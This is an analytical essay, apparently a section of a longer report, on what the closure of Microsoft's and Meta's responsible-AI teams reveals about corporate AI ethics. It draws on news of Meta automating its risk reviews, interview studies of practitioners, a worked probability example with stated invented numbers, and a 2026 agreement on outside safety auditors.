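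Meta's later conduct is better evidence than its statements of whether the work moved into product teams, although most of what is public concerns its privacy and risk reviewers. These reviewers were not the Responsible AI team, but their work overlapped with that team's. For example, one of the standards in Meta's privacy review is fairness, which includes reducing risks to vulnerable groups.

In 2024 this system looked like a strong version of embedding. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* said that more than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy, some of them inside product groups, and that the company reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and uses of data a month. A team of experts from different fields decided whether a project had to change before launch. If the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior leaders and ultimately to the chief executive.

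Meta began to change this balance the next year. *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* (Huang, February 2025) described an internal post that gave product teams the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, leaving privacy teams with less power to delay a launch. Executives said the privacy reviews, which Meta had introduced after serious privacy failures, had slowed the company down.

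In May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision" from AI software, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request a human review.

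Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex questions, and that it audited the software's decisions. If both this reply and the 90 per cent figure are right, Meta regards about nine in ten of its product changes as low-risk. Yet the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent or false content.

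Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineers, but it also judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Much depends on whether privacy or speed counts for more when the two conflict.

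Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She thought automation could remove duplicated work and that a company would need it to achieve both speed and quality, provided people checked the results. This is a reasonable defence of automating routine reviews, but not of also giving product teams the final say.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk staff. Most of those affected had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy and compliance, told employees that automation had made the reviews more accurate and reliable. People would still review "high or novel risk" products, while AI would handle low-risk updates and people would audit them later. A spokesman, Thomas Richards, said the changes reflected "the maturity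 of our program", as quoted in Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. Meta also dismissed 600 people from its main AI division in the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

In 2023 Meta moved specialists closer to its product teams, which might give an ethicist more influence over a design. In 2025 it moved decisions to the product teams and reduced the number of specialists who reviewed those decisions. This leaves the judgment to people whose main job is to launch the product, with software to advise them. Outside rules still set some limits. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to carry out privacy reviews, according to current and former employees, and its Irish headquarters still makes decisions about products and data in the European Union.

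### How much evidence each company has published

Microsoft has published more about responsible AI than Meta has. In 2023 it gave a headcount, including the number of full-time staff, and it now publishes annual review totals, the criteria for its strictest reviews and several worked examples. Meta's most detailed figures concern privacy, and its count of 3,000 staff is out of date. Meta has since cut its risk reviewers and, in May 2026, began laying off about 10 per cent of its workforce (NPR, *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026).

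Meta's fullest recent account is *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), which describes a system that carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases, AI makes a first pass and experts check its accuracy. Meta aims to make manual work the fallback. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures to support this and doesn't say how many experts remain to check the AI's work.

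Meta has produced such figures in answer to critics. In November 2026 employees told the *Guardian* that Meta's use of AI to moderate posts was "a mess" and that some teams had lost a third to a half of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's reply that in its latest tests AI systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Meta ran those tests itself, but they do measure results. For product reviews, the equivalent would be the share of launches that reviewers delayed or changed and the share of harmful features that they missed. Neither Protti's account nor Microsoft's 2026 section on releases gives either figure.

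## How much the closure of a team can prove

Researchers who have interviewed responsible-AI staff tend to conclude that the staff are often sincere, and that their colleagues usually agree with their aims, but that the staff lack the authority to make a product team change anything. Neither the critics nor the companies put forward this view. If it is right, a company can employ a serious team for years without much constraint on its products, and closing the team may change less than either side supposes.

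### Decoupling

Sociologists call this kind of gap decoupling. An organisation under outside pressure adopts a formal policy that makes it look legitimate, while its daily work goes on much as before. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where people do not follow the rule, from a gap between means and ends, where people follow the rule but it does little to achieve its intended result.

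Their example is a school, where a principal may announce a new way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers adopt it. Even if teachers do, the school may play down the measurements that would show whether pupils learn more.

A company that publishes a fairness principle but never tests its products has decoupled policy from practice. A company that tests every product, files the results and releases the products unchanged has decoupled means from ends. Ali and colleagues expected the second form to be common in AI ethics. The public now treats an ignored policy as a moral failure, so companies have good reason to carry out the procedures a policy requires, but the effects of those procedures are hard to measure.

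Decoupling, unlike ethics washing, can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Ali and colleagues call the ethics-washing reading "overly simplistic", because individual employees sometimes get products changed. The case described in Microsoft's Bing Image Creator memo looks like a gap between means and ends, because the team did its testing but, by the employees' account, Microsoft adopted neither of the team's main remedies.

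### Why sincere staff get little done

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. In 2022, before Microsoft or Meta closed its team, they had also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Two later studies support much of their account. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson spoke to 16 people at 13 companies that summer about what makes companies take the work more seriously.

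The first barrier Ali and colleagues found is that companies prioritize product launches. Product managers control the time and money, and they often consult responsible-AI staff only when a product is nearly finished. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining an important project three months before launch and hearing that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

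Ethics is also hard to measure, while companies judge product teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users. One intern had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by ignoring harmful activity than by limiting it, and never saw strong enough evidence. Measuring harm does not solve the problem by itself. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff had far more control over measuring a harm than over reducing it, because measuring it does not interfere with anyone's plans.

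The third barrier is constant reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Staff who cannot give orders depend on knowing the people they need to persuade, and reorganisations break up those relationships and scatter knowledge of what the company has already tried.

Staff adapt by making their requests easier to accept. One of Ali's interviewees rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offers to help them make a better product instead. A practitioner quoted by Wang and colleagues said, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." According to Ahlawat and colleagues, arguments about regulation, product quality and public crises work best, but they lead to a "minimum viable ethics" that neglects everything else. Some interviewees had seen their teams' goals shift towards legal compliance, and *Business Insider* reported the same of Meta's team.

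These studies rely heavily on people who feel thwarted, and specialists in any field may think they deserve more power. But several of those who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues thought that product managers should make the final decision. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements. There is also a little evidence from product managers. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten they knew at large technology companies, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

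### Changes since the first interviews

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible-AI work or build AI products, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found progress. Many developers in the earlier studies had not thought of fairness as relevant to their jobs. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Testing for bias had often depended on a motivated individual or a public scandal, but studies since 2023 describe more established procedures.

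Organisational support has improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work. Deng and colleagues found a particular shortage of staff who work on design, users and policy, and wrote that these jobs are often insecure. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team came close to fitting this description.

The review offers some support for both central teams and embedding. Deng and colleagues recommend building responsible AI into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, because companies under time pressure easily drop work that runs alongside them. This supports the companies' case for embedding. But Deng and colleagues also recommend dedicated staff, a named owner for the results, a route for raising concerns and explicit authority over decisions. Without these, the work of embedded specialists would depend on goodwill.

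The research cannot settle which structure works better. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. Most of the studies also concern older, predictive AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings hold for generative AI, the technology behind the 2023 rush, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

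Five of the review's nine authors list Microsoft Research as their affiliation, which could bias their reports of progress in the industry. However, their findings on support for the work are hardly flattering to an employer.

### Whether the checking shrank or moved

Microsoft's employees said the closure left a gap in how products were checked, but John Montgomery had told them in October 2022 that the central team was "devolving its abilities and responsibilities" to product teams. Both accounts can be right, because if reorganisations destroy relationships and knowledge, as Ali and colleagues found, a company can keep every employee and still lose some of its ability to find problems. A former team member may come to know one product very well but no longer compares it with the others, and now probably reports to someone whose main task is to release it.

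Meta's responsible-AI team had lost much of its staff before the company split it up in November 2023. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out Its Responsible AI Team* cites *Business Insider*'s report that the team's headcount had halved by October, a larger drop than in Benzinga's summary of the same report. Meta redistributed the remaining staff in November, so most of the damage happened before the split.

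### Whether the teams could ever stop a launch

Neither team could block a product. The interview studies suggest that this was normal, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft or Meta was unusually insincere. Rejected advice is also common. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were never carried out.

A team without a veto may still have influence. One scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. Closing a team like the scientist's would end these small compromises, which outsiders rarely hear about.

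Some companies have binding reviews. Ahlawat and colleagues describe required release procedures in which a product team must make essential changes before launch and may leave others for later. Microsoft kept its own reviews of sensitive uses after the closure. But a reviewer can block a product only if someone has noticed the problem, and an advisory team helps find problems. So the closure probably weakened Microsoft's ability to notice harm more than its formal power to prevent it.

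### From responsible AI to AI safety

Some people cite the closures as evidence that companies' work on AI safety is also public relations. It is reasonable to see a connection, because the same executives decide how quickly to release a product, and a test for dangerous capabilities can delay a launch just as a test for bias can. Two of the barriers may be higher for AI safety. Catastrophes that have not happened are harder to measure than biased advertisements, and companies in 2023 faced established laws on privacy and discrimination but hardly any on dangerous AI capabilities. Lawyers were the strongest allies of the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, and safety researchers had fewer lawyers on their side.

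Companies may value responsible-AI work and safety research differently. A developer has a commercial reason to want a model that obeys instructions, and some executives worry more about a catastrophe than about an unfair advertisement. One of Wang's interviewees described people who "truly deeply care about AI safety" and who could be persuaded to care about fairness if someone presented it as a safety issue. A company run by such people might cut its responsible-AI staff and expand its safety research.

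The closures therefore give some reason to expect that commercial pressure will also weaken AI-safety work, but very little reason to think that such work is a pretence. How a company treats its safety researchers is much better evidence of whether the work is sincere. OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Superalignment team in 2024 bears directly on that question.

### A worked example

How far a closure should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out 50 per cent confident that a company's commitments are mainly for show. The reader thinks such a company has a 60 per cent chance of closing its ethics team in a given period, and any other company a 30 per cent chance.

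In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 have commitments that are for show. Thirty of those 50 close their teams, and so do 15 of the other 50. Of the 45 companies that closed a team, 30 had commitments that were for show, so a reader who hears of a closure should become 67 per cent confident that the company's commitments were for show.

Suppose instead that times are hard and the other companies have a 50 per cent chance of closing their teams. Twenty-five of them do so, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 30 out of 55, or 55 per cent. The same closure is weaker evidence in this case because a sincere company was nearly as likely to close its team as an insincere one.

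| Chance of a closure if the commitments are for show | Chance of a closure otherwise | Reader's confidence after a closure that they are for show |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 50% | 38% |

There are good reasons to put the second number fairly high for 2023. Microsoft closed its team during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees across the company, according to Platformer. Reorganisations are also routine in the industry, and Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that responsible-AI work tends to grow in good economic times and shrink in bad ones.

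The table's last row covers the case where a company that keeps a team for show is less likely to close it than a sincere company is. This could happen because a team of seven is a cheap way for a company as large as Microsoft to look responsible, and closing it brought a week of bad headlines. Seven of Wang's 16 interviewees said publicity about companies that had mistreated or shed their responsible-AI teams gave other companies a reason to set themselves apart. If appearances were all that mattered, keeping the team might have been the better choice. But a company may stop spending money on appearances once investors care more about its chatbot.

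Several closures are stronger evidence than one, but less so if they share a cause. With the first pair of invented numbers, two independent closures at the same company would raise the reader's confidence to 80 per cent. If a single round of cost-cutting caused both, the second would add almost no evidence. The same caution applies to counting the companies that cut responsible-AI staff in 2022 and 2023.

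### What would make a closure more telling

A closure is stronger evidence when the innocent explanations for it are weak. It would count for more if the company were hiring everywhere else, if it came soon after the team had objected to a particular product, or if the team had held the power to delay a release and nobody inherited that power. Microsoft's closure is weaker evidence because it came amid general layoffs and left other responsible-AI groups in place. Montgomery's recorded remarks about speed strengthen it, because they connect the earlier break-up of the team to the rush to release OpenAI's models. But the remarks are consistent both with commitments made for show and with sincere ones too weak to survive the pressure, so they help little in deciding which kind Microsoft's were.

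Changes in who makes decisions are usually more informative than changes in which team people work on. In 2025, for example, Meta moved to give product teams the final say over privacy risks.

A record of the disagreements themselves would be even better. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies count how often they approve a product update even though it exceeds the limit on a measure of bias. Critics would have strong evidence if this became much more common after a company closed its ethics team, while the company could fairly say that the work had moved if the rate stayed level.

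### Outside checks

Outsiders can rarely see such records, which is one reason to want an auditor. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. The Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Microsoft.

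The companies also promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant to check, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by that date to review whether the company is keeping to the agreement. Checking how models get into computer systems is AI safety work, and an auditor assigned to it might never look at bias or artists' rights, which the teams closed in 2023 worked on.

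Anyone who doubts that closing a team proves much should also be unimpressed by a promise to create one. A company can form a team by renaming a group of existing employees, and the team's members may have no more authority than the staff in the interview studies. An outside auditor could add something, because its staff do not depend on a product manager for promotion. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Deng and colleagues warn that evaluators a company hires are not truly independent, because they make the assessments it has chosen, on terms it controls.

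Deng and colleagues also worry about "symbolic compliance", in which companies set up committees and procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing what they do. The agreement leaves room for this, since its pledges are voluntary. The companies have a date for hiring their auditors, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.
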